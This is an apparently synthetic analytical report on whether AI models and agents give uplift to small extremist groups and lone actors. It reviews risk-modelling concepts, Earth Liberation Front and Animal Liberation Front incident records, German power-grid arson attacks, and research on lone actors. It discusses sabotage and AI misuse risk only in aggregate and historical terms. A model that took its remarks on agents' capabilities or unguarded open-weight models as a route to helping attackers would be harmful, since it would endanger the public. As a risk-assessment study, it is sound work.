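# Whether AI assistance changes the threat from small ideologically motivated groups

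## What intent, capability and uplift mean

Many people who are prepared to break the law for a political cause act in small groups, meaning a handful of people without a state or a large organisation behind them. Others are lone actors, who carry out an attack alone even if they had contact with others beforehand. Radical environmentalists have acted in both ways. Both small groups and lone actors commit sabotage, which is deliberate damage to property or disruption of a service, as distinct from attacks on people. They have usually done less damage than they threatened, and one explanation is that they lacked the skill to do more. AI systems that plan and write code might now supply that skill, especially for sabotage through computers.

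A group of four people might want to shut down a company they regard as ruinous, and have a laptop and an AI subscription between them. In 2020 their outside help would have been search engines, books, web forums and any technically minded friend they could persuade to join. In September 2026 OpenAI put its model GPT-6 Astra on general release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI tightened its protections against harmful use at the same time, so a subscriber does not automatically get everything the model can do. What the four could do now that they could not do in 2020 depends on what they want, what they can already do, and what the AI adds to the help they would have had without it.

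### Intent, capability and the gap between them

Intent is the wish and willingness to cause a given kind of harm. Capability is the skill, knowledge, money, people and access needed to cause it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes a similar distinction in its *Risk Lexicon* (2010), where an adversary may have intent without capability but a "threat" has both. The Biden administration's counterterrorism strategy also treated threat as a matter of both intent and capability, according to *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

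The intent-capability gap is the difference between the harm an actor wants to do and the harm it can do. The gap is only meaningful for a particular kind of harm. A group may be fully able to wreck a bulldozer but nowhere near able to black out a city, and its members may want to wreck bulldozers but be appalled by the idea of a blackout. A record of small damage therefore has at least two possible explanations. The group may have wanted to do more but been unable to, in which case better help is dangerous. Or it may have done roughly what it wanted, and better help changes little.

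Intent and capability partly depend on each other, which makes the readings harder to separate. People tend to plan what they think they can pull off. DHS counts fences and patrols as deterrents partly because they lower an adversary's confidence of success. It seems to follow that anything that raises that confidence, including an encouraging chatbot, could turn a vague wish into a plan. Outsiders also can't observe intent or capability directly, and groups advertise their aims and abilities at some times and hide them at others. According to *Danger Zone*, US intelligence had indicators but failed to recognise that al-Qa'ida's branch in Yemen intended to strike the United States until the branch tried to bring down an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009.

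### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much better someone does with AI than with the best help otherwise available, such as a search engine. If a chatbot gives a user something they could have found on the first page of search results, the uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming.

People in the field do not use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several usages. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human. These are different quantities, so one can be large while another is small.

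Measured uplift depends just as much on the baseline. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, the company assesses whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would give. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, uses internet access as its baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a related idea, marginal risk, as the risk a model's release adds beyond that from existing models or other technologies. A new model could add almost no marginal risk because last year's model already gave the same help, and still offer much more help than a search engine.

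The fixed baseline is better for comparing 2020 with now, because comparing each model only with its predecessor can make a large change look like a series of small ones. OpenAI's standard may change, though. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the performance of a person with AI divided by the performance of a person alone:

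U = (human with AI) ÷ (human alone)

A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that the person does five times as well. The ratio allows comparison between quite different tasks, but it is awkward for rare harms. Going from one success in a thousand attempts to five gives the same ratio as going from 10% to 50%, and the ratio is undefined if nobody succeeds alone, which is the case people worry about most. The underlying success rates therefore need to be reported with it. People working "alone" also need to have a search engine, or the ratio doesn't measure uplift as defined above.

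### Four factors

Doing better can mean several things. A common way to keep them apart is to write expected harm as a product:

**expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success**

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds its risk models from these four factors, counting attempts per year and measuring harm in dollars. The paper then estimates the factors, but their product is useful even without numbers, because anyone who uses it to argue that "AI makes attacks easier" has to specify which factor AI changes.

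AI might enable more people to attempt attacks, or let the same people attempt them more often. Murray and colleagues call growth in the number of attacks "volume uplift". AI might also make each attempt more likely to succeed, which they call "efficacy uplift". Or it might bring larger, more valuable and better-defended victims within reach, which they call "target uplift" and which mostly increases the harm per successful attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk in terms of two of these changes, lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and greater impact.

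Savings of time and money have no separate term and affect expected harm only by changing the other terms. More people will start a plan that takes a weekend instead of a year, and the same people can repeat it. If they would have made exactly one attempt either way, the saving changes the expected harm little.

The terms also affect one another. People who can make an attempt only with AI's help are likely to be less able than those who managed without it, so the average chance of success could fall while the number of successes rises. Bigger targets may also be better defended. And "harm per success" is an average over outcomes that vary enormously. *Danger Zone* notes that the severity of terrorist attacks roughly follows a power law, in which small events are common and very large ones are rare but not negligible. A long run of minor incidents is therefore a poor guide to how severe the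 worst future attack will be.

### The limiting step

The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, since an attack usually takes several steps and fails if any necessary one fails. In a DHS example, guards fail to stop an attempted attack with probability 0.1, and security equipment then fails to stop it with probability 0.3. The attack succeeds only if both fail, so its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

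Suppose the attacker now finds help that beats the equipment every time. The chance of success rises from 3% to 10%, but better help of the same kind can't raise it further, because the guards still stop nine attempts in ten. If an attack needs every one of its steps, its chance of success can't exceed the chance of getting through the hardest one, which is called the limiting step. AI that helps with every step except that one can't raise the chance of success above this limit.

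The limiting step for a small group could plausibly be getting money, gaining physical access to a site, finding an accomplice it can trust, or acquiring tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not convey. Most of the disagreement about AI and small groups is about whether the limiting step is one of these or something a language model can supply, which is an empirical question.

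An attacker can get round the ceiling by using a different technique or by trying repeatedly. Murray and colleagues require success at every step of an attack, but they allow that any one of several techniques may be enough within a step, so a hard step limits an attacker only if every alternative is hard too. They also concede that treating steps as all-or-nothing is a simplification, since real attackers often partly succeed. If attempts are independent, twenty attempts with a 10% chance each will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repetition is more useful to someone who works remotely and can fail unnoticed than to someone who risks arrest at a fence each time.

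When would-be attackers cannot gather the information or resources to begin, Murray and colleagues record this as fewer attempts, not as a lower chance of success. A plot that ends this early leaves no failed attack for researchers to count.

### Chatbots and agents

How far down the list of steps AI can help depends on whether people run it as a chatbot or as an agent. A chatbot is an AI model that answers a user's questions and leaves the user to act, while an AI agent carries out a task itself, using software tools over many steps. The underlying model may be the same, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to the same language models operating in either form. The difference is in the tools the model is given. People used to worry mainly about language models providing harmful information, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out,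 whereas agents have tools that let them send emails, run code and change databases, sometimes irreversibly.

A chatbot's user still has to carry out every step, so the user's lack of skill remains a limit. An agent can take over some steps entirely, and several agents can work at once, so agents could raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Agents also complicate the idea of helping a person. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* offers a second ratio, which compares a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone. If the agent does all the work, this ratio is 1 because the person contributes nothing, but the uplift may be very large. Uplift is the relevant measure for a small group because it shows how much more the group can do with AI than without it.

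In either form, what a model can do can differ from what a given user can get from it. Developers apply safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans. These safeguards do not bind someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter outside the developer's control.

### Office networks, physical machinery and what counts as sabotage

The idea that AI closes the gap looks strongest for cyber sabotage, because an AI agent acts through computers. But an office network, which holds email, payroll and documents, is different from operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as pumps, power lines and refrigeration. An intruder who can read a water company's email would still have to get from the office network into the systems that run the pumps, then understand the physical process well enough to disturb it. Either step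 could be the limiting one.

Cyber sabotage is sabotage done through computers. It excludes data theft, where the victim loses secrets but keeps operating, and defacement, where the attacker replaces a web page with a slogan. It also excludes flooding a website with traffic, which generally interrupts a service only while the flood lasts. Wiping the machines in an office would count, even though it involves no operational technology. Murray and colleagues likewise use separate scenarios for data theft, flooding, and sabotage that crosses from an office network into industrial controls. The everyday term "cyberattack" is much broader. Bengio and colleagues define it as a malicious attempt to gain access to a system, for example to steal or destroy information, so a rising count of cyberattacks could consist entirely of theft.

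### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all four factors. Incident records show what groups did and how much damage followed, but they miss abandoned plans and seldom reveal whether a group stopped because it lacked the skill or the will. Studies of individual attackers give more insight into this, though they mostly cover people who acted or were caught by the police. Experiments can isolate what AI adds by randomly giving it to some participants and not others, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against treating a single trial of one model, one task and one set of people as evidence about AI in general. Tests of AI models can establish whether a model agrees to a harmful request, but not whether its help would have worked. Documented cases show that extremists and intruders have used AI, but cannot show what would have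 happened without it. Risk models combine these kinds of evidence and rely on expert judgement where data are missing.

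## Incident records of radical environmental and other small groups

People acting in the name of the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) or the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) have committed most of the recorded crime by radical environmentalists and animal rights activists in the United States. ALF supporters attack businesses and laboratories that use animals. ELF supporters attack companies and building projects that they blame for destroying nature. Both usually claim responsibility for their attacks, so the record is unusually full and can help show whether small groups did little damage because they lacked skill.

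Neither name belongs to an organisation in the usual sense. A few people who trust each other form a cell, choose a target, act, and then claim the attack under one of the names. Researchers call this leaderless resistance. Chermak, Freilich and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists*, found the pattern among people whom courts had convicted of such attacks. Nearly 79% of their offender records describe members of informal groups, 9% members of a formal group and 5% lone actors. Only about 2% describe a leader. (The study enters a person once for each offence, so prolific attackers weigh more heavily in these percentages.)

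The cell structure protects a movement because an arrested member can identify only the few people they worked with. It also limits what each cell can do. Cells have no training camp and little money, and 71% of the records with information on financing show no financial support. A cell has to rely mostly on what its own members know, so outside help with planning could in principle matter a lot.

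### The dispute over "eco-terrorism"

The FBI has long treated these attacks as terrorism. In testimony to Congress in 2002, its domestic terrorism chief, James Jarboe, defined eco-terrorism to include criminal violence against property as well as people. In 2008 an FBI agent still described eco-terrorists as the "number one threat".

Michael Loadenthal, a sociologist who has spent years cataloguing the attacks, rejects the word "terrorism" for them. He argued in an interview with Fletcher Security Review (2018) that the movements attack property to cost their opponents money, whereas terrorism uses fear to send a threat to a wider audience. By his account, the movements have threatened capital but never life, and it is absurd to group them with jihadists and neo-Nazis. He also objects to calling a simple incendiary device a "bomb" because the word misleads people about what happened.

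Some colleagues have told Loadenthal that he is too close to the movement to judge it. He does not hide his sympathies. He replies that scholars who repeat the government's view have commitments too, and that the studies he criticises rarely explain where their data came from, whereas he has published his methods and data tables.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Hardly any of these attacks count as terrorism if the term requires violence against people, but many do if destroying property to force political change is enough. One part of Loadenthal's case does look weak, because cells that publish a statement after nearly every attack are plainly addressing an audience beyond the property's owner. But according to both Loadenthal and the FBI's own figures, the attackers overwhelmingly targeted property, which is the point that matters for the intent-capability gap. "Sabotage"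 describes these attacks without taking a position on whether they were terrorism.

### Five counts of the same movement

Researchers' totals for these movements differ enormously. Chermak and colleagues cite several earlier ones alongside their own.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Incidents | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chermak and colleagues | 1995–2010 | ELF and ALF arson and bombing in the US | 239 | 15 |
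| Carson, LaFree and Dugan | 1970–2007 | Criminal incidents in the US | 1,069 | 28 |
| FBI | 1996–2002 | Criminal acts in the US | over 600 | 86 |
| Young | 1993–2003 | "Incidents of terrorism" | over 1,400 | 127 |
| Loadenthal | 1973–2010 | All known attacks worldwide | over 27,100 | 713 |

Young found more incidents in 11 years than Carson, LaFree and Dugan found in 38, even though "terrorism" sounds like the narrower category. The totals evidently depend on what each researcher included and where they looked. The choice of years also matters. Colin Beck's 2007 article on ecoterrorism in the United States, in the journal *Mobilization*, covers 1998 to 2005. Those years include the peak in arson and bombing that Chermak and colleagues found in 2003, but not the steep fall in 2006.

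Loadenthal suspected that the usual datasets contained too many large fires and too few of the minor acts that make up most of the activity, such as vandalism and releasing animals. He gathered incidents from more than 280 sources, 73% of them primary sources such as claims of responsibility, and coded each incident for 22 variables. To compare his data fairly with an earlier study, he used only incidents from the groups and years that study covered. For example, he compared a study of ELF incidents from 1996–2001 only with his own ELF incidents from those years.

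How dangerous the movement appears in these numbers depends on which incidents the dataset includes. Serious fires will look typical if it covers only serious fires, but exceptional if it also covers every glued lock. Relying on activists' own claims may inflate the count, since a cell has reasons to exaggerate and nobody may have checked whether a small incident took place.

The two studies' agreement about casualties is more informative than their totals because they come from opposite sides of the political argument. Chermak and colleagues, who had homeland security funding, found no deaths in 239 arsons and bombings, and Loadenthal found practically no deliberate deadly attacks on civilians in a collection more than a hundred times as large.

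### Targets, damage and repeat offenders

Chermak and colleagues looked only at the most serious crimes, so theirs is the best of these studies for judging how much damage small cells could do when they tried. START, the terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland that published the study, classes 62% of the incidents as bombings. The coders counted any attack with an incendiary device as a bombing, even if it only burnt a building. When those cases are added to the arsons, fires make up about nine in ten of the incidents.

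Private homes were the most common target, at 23%. These were typically new or under construction, and ELF cells attacked them to protest urban sprawl. Meat and other food processing plants made up 15%, car and truck dealerships 14%, and universities 11%. Power plants made up 1.7%, or four attacks in sixteen years.

Attacks under the two names had very different targets. Homes were 41% of ELF targets and none of the ALF's, while fur and leather companies were 17% of ALF targets and none of the ELF's. Yet the attackers were often the same people, as 55% of the offender records include connections to both movements. Cells seem to have picked targets that fitted a particular grievance, because if they had attacked whatever they could, the targets should have differed little between the two names.

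Coders rated the damage as minor in 35% of the incidents, moderate in 22%, substantial in 25% and very substantial in 17%, so more than four in ten incidents did serious damage to their target. Because public sources often gave no dollar figure, the coders used their judgement, on a scale running from broken windows to the total destruction of the target. A burnt-out house and a burnt-out factory can therefore both get the highest rating. The ratings show that cells often destroyed or badly damaged what they attacked, but they are a poor guide to the size of the losses.

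The study links 59 convicted individuals to 147 offences. The seven most active had between 7 and 15 offences each and together account for 65, or 44%, while 32 people had one each. Several people can share responsibility for one incident, so these are not 65 separate attacks. Chermak and colleagues worry that repeat offenders learn from experience and become more effective. This is plausible, and would be an example of tacit knowledge, but their tables do not compare the damage people did early and late in their careers.

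None of the convicted offenders had served in the military. Most had at least some college education, which was more common among repeat offenders. The group was fairly educated but had no specialist training, though offenders who were never caught may differ.

### The Vail fire

The best-known ELF attack took place on 19 October 1998 at Vail, a ski resort in Colorado. Fires on the mountain destroyed a large restaurant lodge and the ski patrol's headquarters and damaged several lifts. The resort was about to expand into forest that conservationists regarded as lynx habitat. Nobody was hurt. The usual estimate of the damage is $12 million, which makes the attack one of ELF's most expensive.

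In a statement, the ELF said it had set the fires on behalf of the lynx and advised skiers to go elsewhere until Vail gave up its plans. Vail instead rebuilt the lodge and had opened the new terrain by early 2000.

The attackers belonged to a cell known as "the Family", which Chermak and colleagues link to more than 20 of the incidents in their data. Federal agents made their first arrests in December 2005, seven years after the fire. Prosecutors held two people chiefly responsible for Vail. One died by suicide in jail that month, and the other pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence.

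The Vail fire skews the average damage per act. The FBI's figures for 1996 to 2002 were over 600 criminal acts and more than $40 million in damage, or about $67,000 per act. Excluding Vail cuts the total damage by roughly 30% and the average to about $47,000. A typical act did even less damage, because the total still includes other large fires. *Danger Zone* describes the same heavy-tailed pattern in terrorist attacks generally, where a few events account for much of the harm.

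The fire also counts against the idea that small groups were incapable of doing more harm. A handful of people without state support did $12 million of damage in one night in 1998, the year Google was founded. The Family committed many further attacks over the next three years without attempting a far more serious kind of harm, and stopped in 2001 while its members were still free. A lack of skill does not easily explain this, since the group had already shown it could do more damage than almost anyone else in the movement.

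### Attacks on the German power supply

Small groups in Germany have recently caused much wider disruption. Their causes overlap only partly with environmentalism, and some of the attackers' motives are still uncertain, but the cases show that a few people can disrupt a service many others depend on.

The first large outage followed an arson attack on the power supply of the Adlershof technology park in south-east Berlin. The blackout lasted from 9 to 11 September 2025, according to a parliamentary question by Franco (2025), *Lehren aus dem Blackout vom 09.-11. September im Südosten Berlins*. About 50,000 households and businesses lost power for part of that time, and estimates of the damage went as high as €70 million, according to Mandurino (2026) in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*. That upper estimate is about three times the Vail figure, even after the Vail figure is roughly doubled to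 allow for inflation, and is in the same range as the FBI's total for 600 acts in seven years.

Investigators suspect four people aged 28 to 36 from the far-left scene of the attack. In March 2026 police searched 17 flats and other premises in four cities and towns and seized phones and other equipment. The suspects have gone to court to stop the authorities from examining the seized items. A year after the attack the four were still under investigation, as dpa-AFX reported in *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

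The second attack hit the south-west of the city on 3 January 2026, in snow and frost. It cut power to about 45,000 households, with more than 100,000 people, and 2,200 businesses. Power was not fully restored until 7 January. The expert commission that the mayor appointed afterwards calls this the most serious power cut in Berlin's post-war history (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues, *Resilienz in Berlin*). Hospitals lost power, and the area contained more than 70 care facilities. The commission records no injuries and says the property damage cannot be quantified.

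A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") claimed responsibility. Federal prosecutors opened an investigation into membership of a terrorist organisation, sabotage and arson, according to InternetUA's *Масштабний блекаут у Берліні визнали наслідком терористичного нападу* (2026). In mid-July Koch-Klaucke (2026) reported in *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* that federal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough. Four days later Mandurino relayed, without further details, a report in the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that the police had identified suspects.

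An arson attack caused an outage in Reutlingen, in south-western Germany, in June 2026, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (2026) compared it to the Berlin cases. In early September, attacks hit power installations in Brandenburg, in the east, and within hours near Cologne, in the west. Senior security officials in both states said they could not rule out a foreign power. Police arrested a 48-year-old man on 8 September, according to the Associated Press's *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). B.T.'s *Medier* (2026) reported that a suspect had claimed responsibility for the sabotage in several letters and that the motive appeared to be related to the climate. In October a federal judge put the arrest warrant into effect, according to dpa-AFX's *Sabotage am Stromnetz* (2026). No court has yet tried the case.

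Large or widely separated effects are poor evidence of an advanced attacker. If one man did carry out the series, the officials' first reaction shows that people whose job is to assess such attacks could not tell from the results whether a state or an individual was responsible.

The most recent Berlin attack, a fire on the night of 4–5 October 2026, was much smaller. It cut off power to 19 businesses in the eastern district of Marzahn for 106 minutes. The Berlin Senate, the city's government, gave these figures and said it had no reports of injuries in its reply to *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026* (Kohler and Vallendar 2026), a parliamentary question by two members of the right-wing party AfD. A group calling itself "Kinder des Zorns" ("children of wrath") claimed the attack the same day. *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller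 2026) reports that the group gave anti-capitalist reasons and named three local companies whose products have both military and civilian uses.

Police and domestic intelligence had never come across the group. As of early November they assumed a left-wing motive, had no evidence of a link to the Vulkangruppe, and had not identified the attackers.

### Capability, restraint and policing

The January attack in Berlin cut off about 2,500 times as many customers as the one in Marzahn, and for days instead of minutes. Both were arson, which was also the ELF's main method in the 1990s. The attackers' training is unknown, since no court has established who they were, but arson does not require advanced skill. Attacks that take only ordinary skill can evidently have very different outcomes depending on the circumstances.

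For at least two kinds of harm, lack of ability does not explain why small groups did little damage. In 1998, cells without military training or outside money destroyed property worth millions. Attackers using familiar methods could leave more than 100,000 people in a city without power, many of them for days. Something other than technical knowledge probably limited these harms.

The claim may still hold for larger harms. Nobody in these records blacked out a country or cut a city's power for weeks. Broemme and colleagues note that the January outage affected less than 5% of Berlin's area and 3% of its people, and they warn against simply scaling it up to imagine a citywide crisis. A group that can cause a local outage is not necessarily close to being able to cause a citywide one.

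Self-restraint explains the lack of deaths much better than incapacity does. Killing people does not take more skill than burning down a factory, and the ELF and ALF had published guidelines against harming anyone. With no deaths in 239 attacks, the chance that any given attack would kill somebody was probably below about 1.3% (three divided by the number of attacks, a standard rule of thumb for the upper limit). People who wanted to kill would have had a very different record. But the attackers also had some luck, because fires can kill firefighters or people nobody knew were inside.

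The preference for property has exceptions. About two of the incidents in Chermak and colleagues' data involved letter bombs, which are hard to interpret as attacks on property. Their university category also includes attacks on individual professors who experimented on animals. Loadenthal's statement that the movement has *never* threatened life is therefore too strong, even if the general pattern supports him.

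The German attacks suggest that attackers can become less restrained without becoming more skilled. Whoever cut the power to hospitals and care homes in freezing weather may not have wanted anyone to die, but they accepted a danger to strangers that burning an empty building site does not involve. If more people become willing to accept such dangers, damage could rise sharply even if their capabilities stay the same, and people could easily blame the rise on a new technology that appeared at the same time.

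Policing is harder to assess. Police made at least one arrest in only 34% of the incidents that Chermak and colleagues studied, so attackers usually got away with any single attack, but their risk of being caught grew over a series of attacks. Repeat offenders received an average of 100.6 months in prison. Nearly all defendants pleaded guilty, and some told investigators how their cells worked. Chermak and colleagues suggest that attacks rose when particular cells were active and fell when police caught them.

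The timing fits that suggestion only in part. Attacks fell steeply in 2006, just after the first arrests of Family members. But the Family had stopped attacking five years earlier, so removing its members can't explain the fall. The arrests may have deterred others, or the movement may have been declining anyway. In the four-factor product, policing mainly reduces the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. It does little to reduce the harm from a successful attack.

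The number of people involved was also small. Fifty-nine convicted offenders in sixteen years is very few for a country the size of the United States, even allowing for those who got away. Berlin's domestic intelligence service currently counts 650 people in the city's violence-oriented far left, and most of them have presumably never attacked the grid.

The records suggest that restraint was the main reason for the lack of deaths, and that attacks were rare mainly because few people were willing to carry them out, with policing also playing a part. Lack of skill explains neither well. AI that only supplied technical knowledge would therefore add little to an arson attack, which cells could already carry out, but it could still matter if it made more people feel able to begin. Sabotage through computers may be different because technical skill could well be the limiting factor, and a dataset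 of fires and bombs contains no evidence about it.

### Plans that leave no incident

All of this evidence comes from attacks that happened. Chermak and colleagues included a case only if someone had committed an arson or a bombing, so a cell that spent a year planning something bigger and gave up does not appear. If ten groups wanted to black out a city but abandoned the idea because they could not work out how, the incident record would be the same as if no group had ever wanted to.

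Failed attempts are missing for a similar reason, and without them nobody can calculate the chance of success. A dataset of 100 destroyed buildings could reflect 110 attempts or 1,000. Plots that the police foil sometimes become public and reveal what people intended, but not whether the plot would have worked.

Most of what researchers know about attackers comes from people who were convicted. That sample probably overrepresents careless attackers. It also overrepresents the ELF, because police made arrests in ELF cases significantly more often than in ALF cases. If the most skilful attackers were never caught, researchers can infer little about them from the lack of military training among those convicted.

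Official statistics also have gaps. When Kohler and Vallendar asked how many sabotage attacks Berlin had suffered since 2020, the Senate replied that the police have no definition of a "sabotage attack" and so cannot search for such cases. It could count only cases with a presumed political motive, so an attack that nobody claims may never be counted. The police may also change a case's classification as the investigation proceeds.

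Even when a group claims responsibility for an attack, that may not show how many capable groups exist. "Kinder des Zorns" could be new people inspired by the January outage mentioned in their statement, in which case the ability to carry out such attacks is spreading. They could also be experienced people using a new name, in which case the police have failed to catch the few who already had that ability.

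The case of the 48-year-old may eventually provide some of the information that incident records usually lack. When federal prosecutors took it over on 10 September, the headline of dpa's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026) suggested there were possibly more than 160 sabotage targets. If these turn out to be attacks he planned but never carried out, investigators will have a rare chance to ask why he hadn't gone through with them before the police stopped him.

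## Studies of lone actors and why most stay limited

Some researchers study attackers individually, using court records, news reports and occasionally police files. These sources can show how long someone prepared, who helped them and what went wrong, which a count of incidents can't. Most of this research is about lone actors. Jihadists, far-right extremists and violent opponents of abortion make up most of the samples, and environmentalists only a small share, so the findings don't transfer directly to movements like the ELF. The difference is still useful, because self-restraint may explain why arsonists who tried to avoid hurting people killed nobody, but not why people who set out to kill have usually killed few.

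### How much harm lone actors do

For *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2010), Spaaij searched a terrorism database for attacks by individuals in 15 mostly Western countries between 1968 and May 2007. The search found 72 cases among 5,646 incidents, or 1.28%. That share is somewhat too low, because Spaaij counted all of a person's attacks as one case, while the total counts each incident separately. The deadliest individual in the data killed 18 people over about three years. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder reviewed 109 publications in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. They report that Spaaij's later work, which extends the period to 2010, puts the share at 1.8% and attributes the low death tolls to a gap between what attackers intend and what they are able to do.

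The maximum of 18 deaths depends on Spaaij's definition of a lone actor and the period the data cover. The definition excludes anyone with an accomplice, such as Timothy McVeigh, who had help preparing the Oklahoma City bombing that killed 168 people in 1995. The data end before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and before a man killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016. Lone actors still kill fewer people per attack on average than groups do. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites averages of 0.62 deaths for lone actors and about 1.6 for groups.

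Technical skill doesn't explain the deadliest cases well. Breivik shot most of his victims, and driving a lorry takes no unusual expertise. Lone actors in the United States have also been deadlier than those elsewhere. Schuurman and colleagues suggest this may be because guns are easier to get there. If so, the difference comes from access to guns and has little to do with the attackers' knowledge.

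### Contacts, helpers and leaks

Few lone actors are as isolated as the term suggests. Schuurman and colleagues coded 198 variables for 55 of them, from target selection to weapons practice. They found that 62% had contact with other radicals or extremists, and 31% had belonged to an extremist group. Practical help was less common. Others helped 16% with planning and 29% with preparation, for example by suggesting targets or explaining how to make weapons.

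Many lone actors would have liked more help, and the lack of trusted helpers limits what they can do. In *End of the Lone Wolf* (2017), Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues draw on a three-year project covering 125 cases and argue that people often end up alone because of poor social skills, mental health problems or contempt for potential partners. A Polish man arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament seems to have tried to recruit a cell first and failed. David Copeland, a neo-Nazi who bombed three places in London in 1999, may have done the same.

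Lone actors also tend to give themselves away, a pattern researchers call leakage. Of the 55, 86% revealed their extremist convictions to other people, 58% gave others the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, and 26% revealed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person. *End of the Lone Wolf* describes the 58% as having indicated "actual violent intent", which is stronger than the original finding.

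Leakage rates vary a lot between studies. Kenyon and colleagues cite a study of 120 European cases in which only 46% leaked anything, and about a fifth of those, or roughly one in ten of the whole sample, shared details of the planned attack. In an American study, the rate was 84% before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 76% afterwards. Some of the variation must come from what each team counted as leakage, which could range from telling a colleague that you admire a murderer to naming a target.

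*Bombing Alone* (2014), by Gill, Horgan and Deckert, examined 119 lone actors and found that other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, ideology or intention beforehand, and that the attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive. Gill has suggested that lone actors talk because, if they explain nothing in advance, the public may take the attack for the act of an insane person and miss the cause behind it. People who want recognition for a political act therefore have a motive to reveal themselves that an ordinary burglar lacks.

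An AI adviser could reduce one kind of leakage. Someone who would once have had to ask an acquaintance for technical help could ask a chatbot, and the acquaintance would have no chance to call the police. A developer that monitors for misuse might notice the conversation. But much of the leakage in these studies came from people who wanted others to know what they believed, and AI help would presumably not change that.

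### Why written instructions are not enough

In 2010 the political scientist Michael Kenney argued that terrorists could not learn their trade from the internet alone. He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down and pass on, from practical skill, which they develop by repeating a task and correcting their mistakes, ideally alongside someone experienced. Manuals leave out this practical skill, or tacit knowledge, so a reader may not know which steps matter most or what to do when the result doesn't match the description. On Kenney's account, putting more manuals online does little to produce competent attackers.

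The car bomb plot in London and Glasgow in June 2007 fits his argument. The two attackers, a doctor and an engineer, had researched methods online. Neither of their London bombs exploded, and the only person who died in their attack on Glasgow airport was one of them. Their general education didn't make up for their lack of experience.

Copeland's case is more ambiguous. According to Spaaij, he found instructions online but couldn't put together the ingredients, so he settled for a cruder device. That seems at least as much a problem of access to materials as one of skill. He still killed three people and injured 129 in two weeks. Failure at a sophisticated method is reassuring only if the simpler alternative does much less damage.

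Most lone actors did not practise much even with ordinary weapons. Of the 55 studied by Schuurman and colleagues, 15% had military or paramilitary training, 35% took firearms training and 33% practised shooting by themselves. Those last two figures could be considerably higher, because information was missing for around three in ten of the lone actors. The researchers suggest that limited expertise may help explain why lone actors kill fewer people than groups do.

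*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence of how much online information helped terrorists before AI. It covers 223 people whom British courts had convicted of terrorism offences or who had died carrying out an attack. Of these, 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and the share was 76% from 2012 onwards. Only one in ten had used online resources to get past an obstacle in planning an attack, though other cases may not have appeared in public sources.

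The odds of learning online were 2.64 times as high for lone actors as for members of cells. Among lone actors who had tried and failed to recruit others, the odds were five times as high as for the rest. Gill and colleagues think this is because members of a cell can pool their skills and money, whereas someone alone has to look elsewhere. The internet seems to have partly made up for the lack of human helpers, and AI could do so more fully.

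More recent work links online learning to capability more directly. Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, in *Identifying distinct types of internet use* (2025), used confidential risk assessments of 377 people convicted of terrorism-related offences in England and Wales. They compared three groups: people who had only read about ideology online, people who had also spread propaganda or talked to fellow extremists, and people who had learned about tactics as well as ideology. Those who had learned about tactics were more likely than either other group to have planned or committed an attack. Assessors also rated them as more capable than the second group. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how extreme their mindset was or how engaged they were with the cause.

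People who have already decided to attack have a reason to look up tactics, so the decision could explain the learning instead of the other way round. The capability rating also includes personal knowledge and skills, so someone who has studied tactics may score higher partly for that reason. Still, the study shows that willingness and tactical learning can vary separately, since people with similarly extreme views differed in whether they had learned anything useful for an attack.

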